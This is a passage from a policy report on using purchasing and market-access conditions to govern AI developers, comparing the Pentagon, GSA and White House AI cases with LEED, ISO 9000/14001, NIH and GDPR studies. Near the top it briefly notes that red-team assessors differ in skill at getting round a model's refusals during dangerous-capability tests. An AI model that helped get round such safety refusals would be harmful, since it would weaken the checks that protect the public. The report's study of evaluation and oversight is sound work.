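| Test a model for dangerous capabilities | Confirm that the developer ran the tests, and repeat them; experts do not agree on which tests are enough |
| Keep the risk of severe harm acceptable | Read the developer's reasoning; there is no agreed measure or pass mark |

Protecting model weights is largely an ordinary security problem, so a gatekeeper could adapt much of the NIST standard for it. Tests of a model's capabilities are harder to interpret. Two assessors who try to log in without a second factor will get the same result, but two teams that ask a model for help with a biological weapon may not, because one may be better at getting round its refusals. If a team finds nothing dangerous, the model may be safe, or the team may have asked the wrong questions.

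Security assessments have a milder version of this problem. A contractor can meet all 110 requirements and still suffer a break-in, so the certificate shows only that it took certain measures. But specialists broadly agree that those measures help, whereas they still disagree about which measures matter most for AI models and how well any of them work.

The lack of a test also makes lying harder to punish. Prosecutors could show that MORSECORP's score was wrong because anyone using the same method could recalculate it. If a developer declares that its model's risk is acceptable, prosecutors would have to prove that the developer didn't believe this. A buyer could avoid some of this difficulty by asking for facts instead, such as whether the developer ran a named test before release, kept the results and let an outsider repeat the test. False answers would be fairly easy to expose, but even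 truthful answers would not prove that the model was safe.

A shortage of assessors would take a different form in AI. The Pentagon needed enough assessors for tens of thousands of companies, most of them small. Only a handful of developers train frontier models, so one well-staffed body could examine them all. It would need fewer assessors than CMMC, but they would have to be skilled enough to find dangers that the developers' own staff had missed.

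## Green building and management standards: cases where the spread was measured

The Pentagon's auditors could show that contractors had broken a condition they had accepted, but not how many firms would have followed the standard without that condition, because that takes a comparison group. Researchers have had such groups for LEED, a certificate for green buildings, and for two management standards, ISO 9000 for quality and ISO 14001 for environmental protection. All three have spread widely enough that researchers can compare places where buyers pressed for them with places where buyers did not. None of the three concerns AI or the prevention of severe accidents.

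### Green buildings in California

The US Green Building Council, a non-profit, launched LEED in 1998. A developer registers a project, earns points for measures ranging from installing bicycle racks to cleaning up contaminated land, and receives a certificate if the finished building scores high enough. The fees are less than $3,000, but the extra design work and documents cost about $30,000 for a typical project.

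In the 2000s some Californian cities began requiring their own buildings to meet green standards, usually LEED. Irvine's 2005 policy, for example, covered new public buildings of more than 5,000 square feet. These policies did not bind private developers. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, tested whether private developers adopted LEED anyway, which would be a spillover effect. They used data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008 and excluded from the policy group seven cities that also regulated private buildings.

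Cities with a policy had about 144,000 residents on average, and the others had about 25,000. Residents of the first group were also richer, better educated and more likely to drive a Toyota Prius, a hybrid car used here as a sign of green tastes. Because these differences would have made a simple comparison misleading, Simcoe and Toffel sorted the cities into cells by population and by the Prius's share of registered cars, and dropped every cell that did not contain both kinds of city. They then weighted the remaining cities so that both kinds counted equally within each cell. If a cell held two cities with a policy and eight without, each of the eight counted as a quarter of a city.

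This left 26 cities with a policy and 180 without. The two groups were now similar in size and Prius ownership. The researchers had not matched the cities on income, education, solar installations or votes on environmental ballot measures, but the groups' differences in these were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain them. Berkeley and Oakland dropped out because no city without a policy was similar enough.

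| Outcome | Cities with a policy | Neighbouring cities without one |
|---|---|---|
| Extra private LEED registrations per year of policy | 2.11 | 0.15 |
| Extra accredited professionals per year of policy | 9.2 (weak evidence) | 0.71 |
| Before-and-after change in the yearly growth of registrations | 1.13 (not significant) | 0.05 |
| Before-and-after change in the yearly growth of accreditations | 3.63 (not significant) | 0.24 |

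The accredited professionals are architects, engineers, builders and others who have passed an exam on LEED.

By 2008, a city like Irvine had had its policy for three years. At the first estimate of 2.11 extra registrations a year, private developers there would have registered about 6.3 more projects than in a matched city with no policy. The standard error is 0.69, so the plausible range is about 0.8 to 3.5 extra registrations a year, or 2 to 10 over the three years. The policy probably had an effect, but its size is quite uncertain.

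Simcoe and Toffel describe the effect as a 30 percent increase. That figure divides one year's gain by the average city's total for all eight years, 7.4 registrations. The gain is a far larger percentage of the average for a single year, 0.92. Neither baseline is ideal, because annual LEED registrations were growing quickly by the end of the period.

### Would greener cities have changed anyway?

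Matching removes only the differences researchers can measure. A city council might adopt a green policy because local developers are already enthusiastic about green building, which census data don't show. Simcoe and Toffel made several further checks.

Comparing each city before and after its policy removes the effect of any fixed differences between cities, measured or not. In this comparison, the estimates for cities with a policy stayed positive but were no longer statistically significant. The sample may have been too small, with only 26 such cities, but this result is the weakest point in the evidence.

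Simcoe and Toffel also studied 80 cities that had no policy but bordered a city that did. Private registrations rose in these cities too, and this result held in the before-and-after comparison. Officials in these cities had not adopted a policy, so an unusually green council or faster permits for green buildings could not easily explain the rise. The result for accredited professionals is less clear, because professionals in the neighbouring cities were already gaining accreditation faster than those in matched cities before the policies began. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that public discussion ahead of the policies may explain this.

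Simcoe and Toffel favour the explanation that developers were waiting for local architects and builders to learn LEED, while the architects and builders were waiting for developers to ask for it, and that the policies ended the wait by guaranteeing some work. Greater awareness of LEED is a less likely explanation, because the policies did not have more effect where residents already cared about the environment. Cheaper green materials and services are also less likely, because the policies did not have more effect in small cities.

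This explanation requires developers and specialists to respond to each other. A correlation between LEED projects and LEED specialists can't show that, because either could be causing the other. The study therefore used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the supply of specialists in a city but has no other influence on its developers. It used green policies in cities 25 to 50 miles away, since architects often work at that distance. The study estimated that doubling the number of specialists within 25 miles led to about 0.4 more private registrations in a city. For the reverse effect, it used the number of new buildings as the instrument and estimated that each private registration led to about three more specialists. Both estimates assume that the instrument has no other route of influence, which nobody can fully test.

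A rival explanation, which is hard to exclude, is that developers in cities with a policy expected the council to extend it to private buildings and prepared early. The policy would still have had an effect, but through the prospect of a mandate rather than the city's purchases.

### ISO 9000 and pressure from customers

An ISO 9000 certificate shows that an outside auditor has examined how a firm documents and controls its production, but it does not certify the quality of the product. Certification cost an average of $187,000 in 1996, and studies disagreed about whether it improved quality or sales, so efficiency alone did not seem to explain its rapid spread.

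In *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (2002), Guler, Guillén and Macpherson counted ISO 9000 certificates in 85 countries from 1993 to 1998, a period in which the world total rose from about 47,000 to 272,000. Many government agencies required their contractors to be certified, and in a 1991 survey of large firms in five European countries, more than half required certification of their suppliers. Guler and colleagues had no worldwide record of these requirements, so they measured each country's exposure to them indirectly.

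| Possible source of pressure | Measure | Rise in certificates if the measure is 10 percent higher | Significant in a simpler model too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state as a buyer | Government consumption as a share of the economy | 4.5 percent | No |
| Multinational companies | Foreign investment in the country as a share of the economy | 3.6 percent | Yes |
| Trading partners | Certificates in countries it trades with heavily | 7.1 percent | Yes |
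| Competitors | Certificates in countries that trade in the same kinds of goods | 1.4 percent | No |

The last two measures are meant to separate pressure from imitation. Suppose Portuguese and Turkish firms both export textiles, but to different countries. If certificates multiply in Turkey and Portuguese firms then seek them too, the Portuguese firms are more likely to be copying or keeping up with a rival, since no Turkish customer has required certification. If certificates multiply in Germany, which buys much of what Portugal exports, customers' demands are a better explanation.

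Guler and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is incomplete. A Portuguese firm that deals with certified German companies may face a demand to certify, or may learn from them and decide that certification is sensible. The trade measure also counts imports, although suppliers have less power than customers to demand a certificate. Government consumption is a rough measure too, because it includes spending on schools and health care, though leaving out education spending barely changed the measure.

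Guler and colleagues also tested whether countries with more technical expertise, measured by publications on engineering and quality, adopted the standard faster. They found no effect in their main model, which adjusted for each country's wealth, workforce, European Union membership and characteristics that don't change over time. The finding on multinationals and trading partners is the firmest because it held up under every method. The evidence that governments spread the standard as buyers is weaker. Guler and colleagues attribute this weakness to the simpler model, whose assumptions don't suit counts of this kind, and they may be right.

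*Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* used a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries and found a pattern consistent with certification spreading partly from customers to their suppliers. Exporting firms may therefore adopt the management practices of the countries they sell to.

### ISO 14001 and export destinations

ISO 14001 requires a firm to set environmental targets, train staff, review its progress and submit to outside audits. Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, followed 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged firms to adopt ISO 14001 when many firms in their country's main export markets had already done so. Critics of globalisation had feared that trade would make countries compete by lowering environmental standards.

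*Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* (2013), a later study of 129 countries from 1997 to 2009, measures this exposure by multiplying the number of certificates in each of a country's export markets by that market's share of the country's exports, then adding up the results. A country that sends 60 percent of its exports to a market with 10,000 certificates and 40 percent to one with 500 scores 6,200. If the shares were 20 and 80 percent, it would score 2,400, even with the same total exports. The study also adjusts for total exports, to separate exporting a lot from exporting to places where the certificate is common. To allow for imitation, it adjusts for certificates in countries that share a border or a language.

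The results narrow the earlier finding considerably, because exposure to certified export markets increased certification only in countries with high levels of corruption. Elsewhere it had no significant effect or a negative one. The proposed reason is that foreign buyers have little need for a private certificate when they trust a country's environmental inspectors, but a clean factory in a country with corrupt inspectors needs another way to show that it is clean. General Motors, Ford and BMW required their overseas suppliers to be certified, while Airbus and Boeing strongly encouraged it.

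Studies that find an effect are easier to publish than studies that find none, so the published record may exaggerate effects. Liston-Heyes and Heyes (2019), in *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?*, pooled 20 years of research and estimated this bias. They found that it was substantial, but that exporting still made firms more likely to adopt the standard after correcting for it.

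Certification may also lead firms to export. Using data on firms in Ecuador, Blyde (2025) found that an ISO 14001 certificate made a firm more likely to start exporting but did not increase how much it exported. Some of the link between exports and certificates may therefore arise because certified firms find foreign customers more easily. This fits the idea of an access condition rather well, since the certificate seems to help firms enter foreign markets.

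### Did certified firms change what they did?

All these studies count certificates or registrations. Simcoe and Toffel did not measure whether the additional LEED buildings used less energy. Guler and colleagues limit their claims to certificates because a firm may hold a certificate for show.

*Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, a study of Greek firms, reports that firms often adopt the standard without connecting it to their business practices, citing Aravind and Christmann (2011) among others. Aravind and Christmann compared certified and uncertified facilities and found no significant difference in environmental performance overall. Only certified facilities that had implemented the standard thoroughly did better than uncertified ones.

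Other researchers have found improvements on average. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. Arocena, Orcos and Zouaghi used newer data, on 583 listed companies in 46 countries from 2009 to 2018, and found that adoption reduced carbon emissions relative to a company's size and increased its profits. If certification is profitable, many of these companies had a reason to adopt it unrelated to any buyer's condition.

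The findings could all be correct despite their differences, because the studies measure different things, including legal compliance, pollution and carbon emissions. The mix of thorough and careless firms probably varies between samples too. The effect of ISO 14001 on pollution also depends on how strict a country's own regulations are, according to Potoski and Prakash (2014) in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*.

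Customers seem to influence how closely a certified firm follows a standard. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified firms in China chose their level of compliance according to what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties they expected. This is the best evidence here for the earlier sketch, in which a condition produces real compliance only if somebody checks. An auditor's visit may not be enough, because firms pay their own auditors, who reportedly rarely fail them.

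Certified firms may also pass demands on to their suppliers. *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* cites research finding that certified Japanese facilities were 40 percent more likely to check how their suppliers treated the environment and 50 percent more likely to insist on particular green practices. This resembles flow-down, but ISO 14001 may not have caused it, since facilities that care about the environment may both seek certification and press their suppliers.

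### What carries over to AI

The lesson about specialists probably transfers best. Developers, buyers and insurers can't rely on outside assessments of AI models while few people can do them, and few people will train for that work until somebody pays for it. A gatekeeper that regularly bought such assessments could help create a profession that also served other customers. Californian cities did this for green building on a small scale, since a policy led to only about one additional government project every two years. The Pentagon's certification programme, by contrast, would have required assessments of tens of thousands of firms before there were enough assessors. But architects can learn LEED through a course and an exam, whereas people learning to test frontier models need access to them, which developers control.

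Simcoe and Toffel advise caution in applying their findings to settings where the government buys a small share of the product, where adopters gain little directly, or where the standard is already mature. The first two warnings apply to AI safety standards, which are not yet mature. US governments pay for about a quarter of all maintenance and repair construction. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, while the company's revenue exceeded $11 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. LEED buildings also rent for 3 to 5 percent more than similar buildings, whereas most of the benefit of preventing a severe AI accident would go to people who aren't the developer's customers.

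The statistical methods work poorly for frontier developers because there are so few developers. Even 26 cities were too few for a firm before-and-after result. Suppose that three of six developers sell to a gatekeeper, and that exactly those three adopt its standard. This is the clearest result such a comparison could produce, but if three developers had adopted the standard for unrelated reasons, there would still be a one in 20 chance that they were the same three. Real cases are less clear-cut. Developers also watch one another closely, so those outside the gatekeeper's reach are not a proper comparison group.

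Adoption of AI governance standards is also harder to count. An ISO 9000 certificate meant much the same in Brazil as in Sweden, and a firm either had one or did not, but two developers that both publish a safety framework may have promised quite different things. Requirements also change quickly. GSA published three versions of its AI clause in under seven months, and Microsoft dropped its ISO/IEC 42001 requirement after about 18 months. A researcher who found that adoption rose after a condition began would have to work out which version the developers had adopted.

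The ISO studies mostly describe a later stage of adoption than the one AI has reached. Guler and colleagues, whose data begin six years after the first certificates, warn that the pressures they found may not operate early on. Delmas and Montes Sancho (2011) ask whether the factors that lead organizations to adopt a management standard differ between its early and later phases. A large buyer's choice may matter more in an early phase because no standard has won yet, but that is also when the buyer is most likely to choose badly. Simcoe and Toffel could not tell whether the cities had locked builders into LEED at the expense of its main rival, the government's Energy Star label. They warn that the danger of lock-in is greater if an industry wrote the standard to avoid stricter regulation.

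These methods would work better on the thousands of companies that build products on other developers' models. If someone published which companies hold which certificates and since when, researchers could match suppliers that face a large customer's AI requirements with similar suppliers that don't. They would learn how buyers spread procedures for managing AI, but not much about the few developers whose models could do the most damage.

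## What the cases share and where they differ

A dozen cases are too few for the statistical methods that researchers used to study green buildings, but comparing the cases can still show which features of an access condition tend to accompany real adoption. In the table below, the rows on the White House accord, genetic engineering and DNA screening concern severe accidents or misuse, as does part of the EU's AI Act. The other rows concern data, permitted uses, customers' identity, state laws, ordinary security, buildings or management procedures.

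| Case | Valued thing | Gatekeeper | Outside option | Requirement | How checked | How long | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA's AI clause | Federal sales through GSA | GSA | Private customers, other federal contracts | Data protection, accuracy, notices | Sellers' documents, government tests | Since October 2026 | No known change for commercial customers |
| "Any lawful use" | Military contracts | Pentagon | Large private market | No limits on lawful uses | Contract terms | Since January 2026 | Anthropic dropped most limits but refused to drop two |
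| White House accord | Nothing formally withheld | None | Not signing | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | Auditor chosen by the company | Since September 2026 | Six signatories |
| AI chips | Advanced US chips | BIS | Chinese chips, smuggling | Control over who uses the chips | Licences, customer checks | Since 2022, with many changes | G42 gave up Chinese hardware; latest rule too new to judge |
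| Microsoft's AI suppliers | Orders from Microsoft | Microsoft | Other corporate customers | ISO/IEC 42001 for sensitive uses | Auditor paid by the supplier | September 2024 to March 2026 | Little evidence of more certificates |
| Genetic engineering | Research grants | NIH | Private funding | Safe containment | Local biosafety committees | Since 1976 | Funded institutions covered; many firms said they complied |
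| DNA screening | Federally funded customers | US research agencies | Private and foreign customers | Screening of orders | Suppliers' declarations; NIST tests under the new policy | Since April 2025, replaced in November 2026 | At least one foreign supplier improved its screening |
| State AI laws | Leftover broadband money | NTIA | States' own budgets | No "onerous" AI laws | No published test | Ordered in December 2025 | Missouri legislators cited the money against a bill |
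| EU AI Act | EU market | European Commission | Sales elsewhere | Documentation; risk controls for the largest models | Reports, inspections, fines | Since August 2025 | Leading US developers stayed; some withheld products earlier |
| Defence cybersecurity | Defence contracts | Pentagon | Civilian customers | 110 security requirements | Mostly self-assessment | Since the end of 2017 | Auditors found basic failures |
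| Green buildings | City building projects | Californian cities | Private projects | LEED certificate | Green Building Council | From the 2000s | Private developers probably registered more projects |
| ISO 9000 and 14001 | Orders from large buyers | Companies and governments | Less demanding buyers | Documented management procedures | Auditor paid by the firm | Since the late 1980s and 1990s | Spread along trade links; mixed effects on practice |

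Researchers and reporters seldom write about conditions that had no effect, so the table probably makes access conditions look more effective than they are.

### Six factors

A condition needs to be attached to something worth having, but a more valuable benefit does not always give the condition more influence. The EU and NIH cases suggest that value matters, because the leading American AI developers stayed in the European market and universities with NIH grants accepted rules for all their laboratories. But defence contractors with valuable contracts skipped basic security for years, while Californian cities bought few green buildings and still seem to have influenced private building developers. Federal AI sales can bring in almost no immediate revenue. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) quotes a GSA official who said agencies could license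 frontier models for $1 or less, and reports that 43 agencies signed up within a few months. Developers who sell at that price presumably want users and later contracts, so the value of federal sales to them depends on what they expect to earn in future.

A gatekeeper also has more leverage when there are few alternatives to what it provides. University biologists could hardly replace NIH funding, nor could G42 easily replace American chips. A single city has much less leverage. Royall (2025), in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*, recounts that San Antonio ran nearly 30 pilots of AI and other new technologies and then added responsible-AI requirements to its purchases, but lacked the market leverage to make them succeed.

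The gatekeeper's own alternatives also matter. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that sellers commonly restrict how customers use a technology, and that a buyer who dislikes the terms can find another seller, as the Pentagon did. The biotechnology firms are evidence against this factor's importance, because they followed NIH's guidelines even though no NIH grant required them to.

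Whether anyone can check a requirement seems to matter more. Defence contractors' false scores are the clearest evidence, and there is similar evidence from web privacy. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* measured tracking on 525 popular websites visited from ten countries, and found about half as many connections to trackers when the visitor was in the EU. According to Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*, most of the reduction was in Germany and Spain, the two places where regulators bring cases. These were also the only EU countries in the study, so the stricter law itself may explain much of the difference.

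Frequent inspection isn't always necessary. A 1965 executive order required large federal contractors to make good-faith efforts to employ minorities in proportion to their share of qualified local workers. Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, notes that officials reviewed only about 1 percent of covered workplaces in 2004, a busy year. Even so, the black share of employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the five years after a workplace first came under the order. Contractors had to keep records of all applicants and hires, which may have made violations easier to prove.

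Buyers of AI have less information and vaguer rules to work with. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, Federal News Network reports. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that GSA's final clause still refers to four supply-chain roles that it no longer defines. The White House accord is even vaguer because it names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

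A gatekeeper must also be able to refuse companies that don't comply. Microsoft's purchasing software makes refusal almost automatic. GSA's March draft would have given companies in its main catalogue 60 days to accept the AI clause or lose access, according to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*. The Pentagon was less able to enforce its cybersecurity certificate requirement, because it needed tens of thousands of suppliers that weren't certified.

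The Anthropic dispute is evidence that credible refusal is not enough to secure compliance, because the Pentagon carried out its threat and still did not get the last two concessions. Anthropic may have doubted the threat at first, since suppliers normally expect to bargain over such terms. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that companies negotiate limits on the government's use of their products, and that regulations set no default limits.

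NIH's guidelines, now 50 years old, are the best evidence that stability helps. By contrast, companies that prepared for the AI Diffusion Rule gained nothing when BIS abandoned it. According to the University of Oxford, the Trump administration also accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it awarded the Pentagon contract in July 2025, but adopted the "any lawful use" policy six months later. It is hard to tell whether stability makes conditions work, because governments are more likely to keep those that already do. NIH also relaxed its rules several times, which helped compliance, so unpredictable change is probably more harmful than change itself. The green building policies had been running for only a few years when researchers measured their effects, which suggests that a condition need not be old to work.

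The cost of offering every customer the same version affects spillover to other customers more than it affects compliance within the gatekeeper's contracts. One requirement in GSA's clause could plausibly spill over. MeriTalk reports that if a model works through intermediate steps such as reasoning or searches, the seller must provide a summary of the recorded steps on screen, through a programming interface and in an audit trail. A developer that builds this for the government could offer it to companies at little extra cost.

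Evidence from the GDPR suggests that the cost of treating users in different markets separately matters less than the Brussels effect implies. *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter 2022) examined the privacy policies of 150 American websites in October 2018 and found that 58 promised more to European visitors than to American ones. Among the sites that had strengthened their policies, the most visited were more likely to give everyone the same rights. If cost were the main reason, one would expect them to be less likely to do so, because a large site can spread the cost of separate treatment over more users. Frankenreiter suggests that some companies wanted good publicity or a reputation for privacy. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* found a moderate Brussels effect, with 28 percent of the popular sites it studied showing cookie banners in all ten countries in its sample.

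### Five tests for the cause of adoption

These factors help predict whether a condition will work, but they can't show why a particular company adopted a standard. Five tests can help determine the reason, and the GDPR and the 1965 order illustrate what each can reveal.

If a condition causes companies to adopt a standard, their practices should change around the time the condition takes effect. The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. Between April and July that year, half of the 357 American websites in Frankenreiter's sample added new text amounting to at least a tenth of their privacy policy. Only 5.6 percent had done so between the previous November and February. Timing is weaker evidence when companies expect a condition and act early, or when a scandal happens at the same time.

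Companies that depend more on the gatekeeper should adopt the standard more often. From April to July 2018, policies on European sites grew by about 60 percent and those on American sites by 17 percent. Policies on American sites known to deal with Europeans grew by 19 percent, only slightly more than the American average. Differences between companies that depend more on the gatekeeper and those that depend less may also have other causes, such as size or industry.

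Companies often repeat a gatekeeper's unusual phrases when they answer it. GDPR-specific language rose from under 3 percent to over 7 percent of the text of American policies. Matching words can identify the source of a standard, but a company may have copied them from a competitor, and they are weak evidence of how the company behaves.

A company that follows a standard only for the customers a condition covers probably does so because of that condition. In April 2018, Airbnb's American policy offered users in general the right to have their data erased. By January 2019, it offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions". Applying a standard to everyone is weaker evidence that the condition had no effect, because a company may do so simply to save money.

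If a company drops a practice once a condition ends, the condition was probably what kept it going. But a practice that continues wasn't necessarily adopted voluntarily, because it can outlast the condition that caused it. Miller found that the black share of employees rose by another 0.8 percentage points in the five years after a workplace was last observed as a federal contractor. The effect was no more persistent at former contractors that later won another contract than at those that didn't, so preparation for future contracts probably doesn't explain it. Miller argues that the affirmative action order for federal contractors led employers to invest in better ways of assessing applicants, which they then kept. Earlier studies found little effect after 1980, which Miller attributes partly to their treating former contractors as unaffected.

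### Applying the tests to two AI cases

The Pentagon explicitly withheld contracts over its "any lawful use" demand, while the White House formally withheld nothing to secure its accord.

| Test | "Any lawful use" | White House accord | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | OpenAI agreed seven weeks after the Pentagon's January memorandum | Followed safety incidents and new state laws; no known link to a purchase | Developers' earlier military terms; when each signatory set up its controls |
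| Exposure | Several suppliers accepted; Anthropic, the first on classified networks, refused | Some large federal suppliers attended but did not sign | Each developer's government revenue; whom the White House asked to sign |
| Wording | OpenAI's published terms follow the Pentagon's formula | Everyone signed the same text, so the test reveals nothing | Full contracts; policies written after the accord |
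| Separate versions | Looser limits for government customers | Controls apply to the whole company | Changes to commercial terms because of either |
| Survival | Condition still in force | No formal condition to remove | Conduct after the demand or political pressure ends |

The timing and wording of OpenAI's contract suggest that the Pentagon shaped it. Tillipman (2026) reports in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the published terms allow any lawful use and tie the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons to existing law and Pentagon policy. The government therefore interprets those limits, whereas Anthropic had wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. After a public backlash, OpenAI announced an amendment that bars anyone from "intentionally" using its system for domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws".

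OpenAI also says it retains control of a "safety stack", technical controls that can check for prohibited uses. Tillipman points out that the public can't tell whether those controls or the "any lawful use" term would prevail if the controls blocked a lawful use. OpenAI may therefore have accepted the looser limit on paper while keeping some of its own limits in practice. According to news reports, Google, Nvidia and other companies also accepted "any lawful use".

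This is conditional adoption only if these companies would otherwise have kept stricter terms. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* reports that Google, OpenAI and xAI had Pentagon prototype contracts alongside Anthropic's in 2025. Comparing the limits in those contracts with the 2026 terms would settle much of the question, but the full texts are not public. The test of separate versions is also less conclusive than it looks, because Anthropic was offering Claude Gov, a version that refuses less when handling classified material, months before the Pentagon's demand. OpenAI was probably not imitating other companies, since the most prominent supplier had just refused. Competition is a more plausible explanation, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that at least one rival, probably xAI, would do whatever the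 government wanted.

There is little evidence that a purchasing condition led signatories to adopt the accord, but the evidence doesn't show whether they adopted it voluntarily or because they feared legislation. It would help most to know when each signatory hired an outside auditor and when it gave an independent board committee responsibility for safety. If some took these steps only after signing, the accord probably changed their practice, though their reason for signing would still be uncertain.

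### Disputes over governing through access

The main attraction of access conditions is speed. GSA's clause took effect a little over seven months after its first draft, whereas the EU began enforcing the AI Act against model developers about five years after proposing it. Conditions can also affect companies far beyond the original contract. Two weeks after the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, Microsoft asked a court to intervene because technology companies would otherwise have to alter products and contracts "immediately", according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026).

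Critics reply that this speed reduces public accountability. Tillipman argues that contracts bind only the parties that sign them and lack the public deliberation and durability of a statute. The public learned of OpenAI's new surveillance terms from a memorandum that Altman posted on X. Sinha (2025), in *AI Procurement and the Capture of Public Purpose*, adds that when only a few vendors qualify for a government's contracts, they can end up setting the government's goals. In digital identity systems, for example, governments adopted vendors' designs that enabled surveillance even though more private designs existed.

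The best answer to this objection is that a gatekeeper can publish its terms and invite comments, as GSA did twice before it rewrote its clause. When a legislature has not acted, this may allow more public debate than the alternatives. But this defence doesn't apply to the Pentagon's AI agreements, because outsiders can't read them in full. Companies that sell to the government also have more reason than most citizens to comment on a contract clause.

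Access conditions may also favour large incumbents, which can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over more sales. Small resellers have little power to negotiate the terms that flow-down requires. PSC asked GSA to phase in the clause and warned that some contractors could bear a disproportionate burden. General laws can favour large incumbents too. After the GDPR took effect, most companies that supply technology to websites lost market share, while Google, the largest, gained.

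The strongest reply is Royall's proposal that public bodies buy together. If 50 cities accept the same test results, a small vendor can qualify once to sell to all of them instead of preparing 50 sets of documents. The GovAI Coalition, through which public agencies cooperate on AI, is already drafting shared contract templates. But joint buying depends on tests that buyers trust, and Royall acknowledges that AI still lacks the independent laboratories and certification that governments rely on for other goods. Any mistake in a shared test would also affect every participating city.

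Gatekeepers can also impose conflicting conditions. The Pentagon's January memorandum favours models without usage limits that might prevent lawful military work, while the EU's code of practice calls for developers of the most capable models to add safeguards where risks are too high. A developer can ease this conflict by keeping a separate military version, much as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. Gatekeepers can also accept the same evidence even when their rules differ, as GSA does with FedRAMP reports. Neither remedy helps if two gatekeepers set incompatible requirements for the same training run.

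The final objection is that a new government can use the same power for a different purpose. President Trump revoked the 1965 order on minority employment in January 2025. In March 2026 he issued another order, under which agencies should not do business with contractors that engage in "racially discriminatory" diversity activities. GSA changed its contract terms to implement it. A developer that expects such reversals has good reason to do the minimum and wait for the next election.

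Statutes offer more protection, and Congress can write a successful condition into law, as it did with FedRAMP. But legislatures also repeal laws, and Miller's results suggest that even a temporary condition can have lasting effects. Lasting effects are most likely where compliance requires an investment that is hard to undo. After a condition ends, a developer may keep the testing team it hired and the secure storage it built for its model weights, but it can reverse a filter change made only for government customers the same day.
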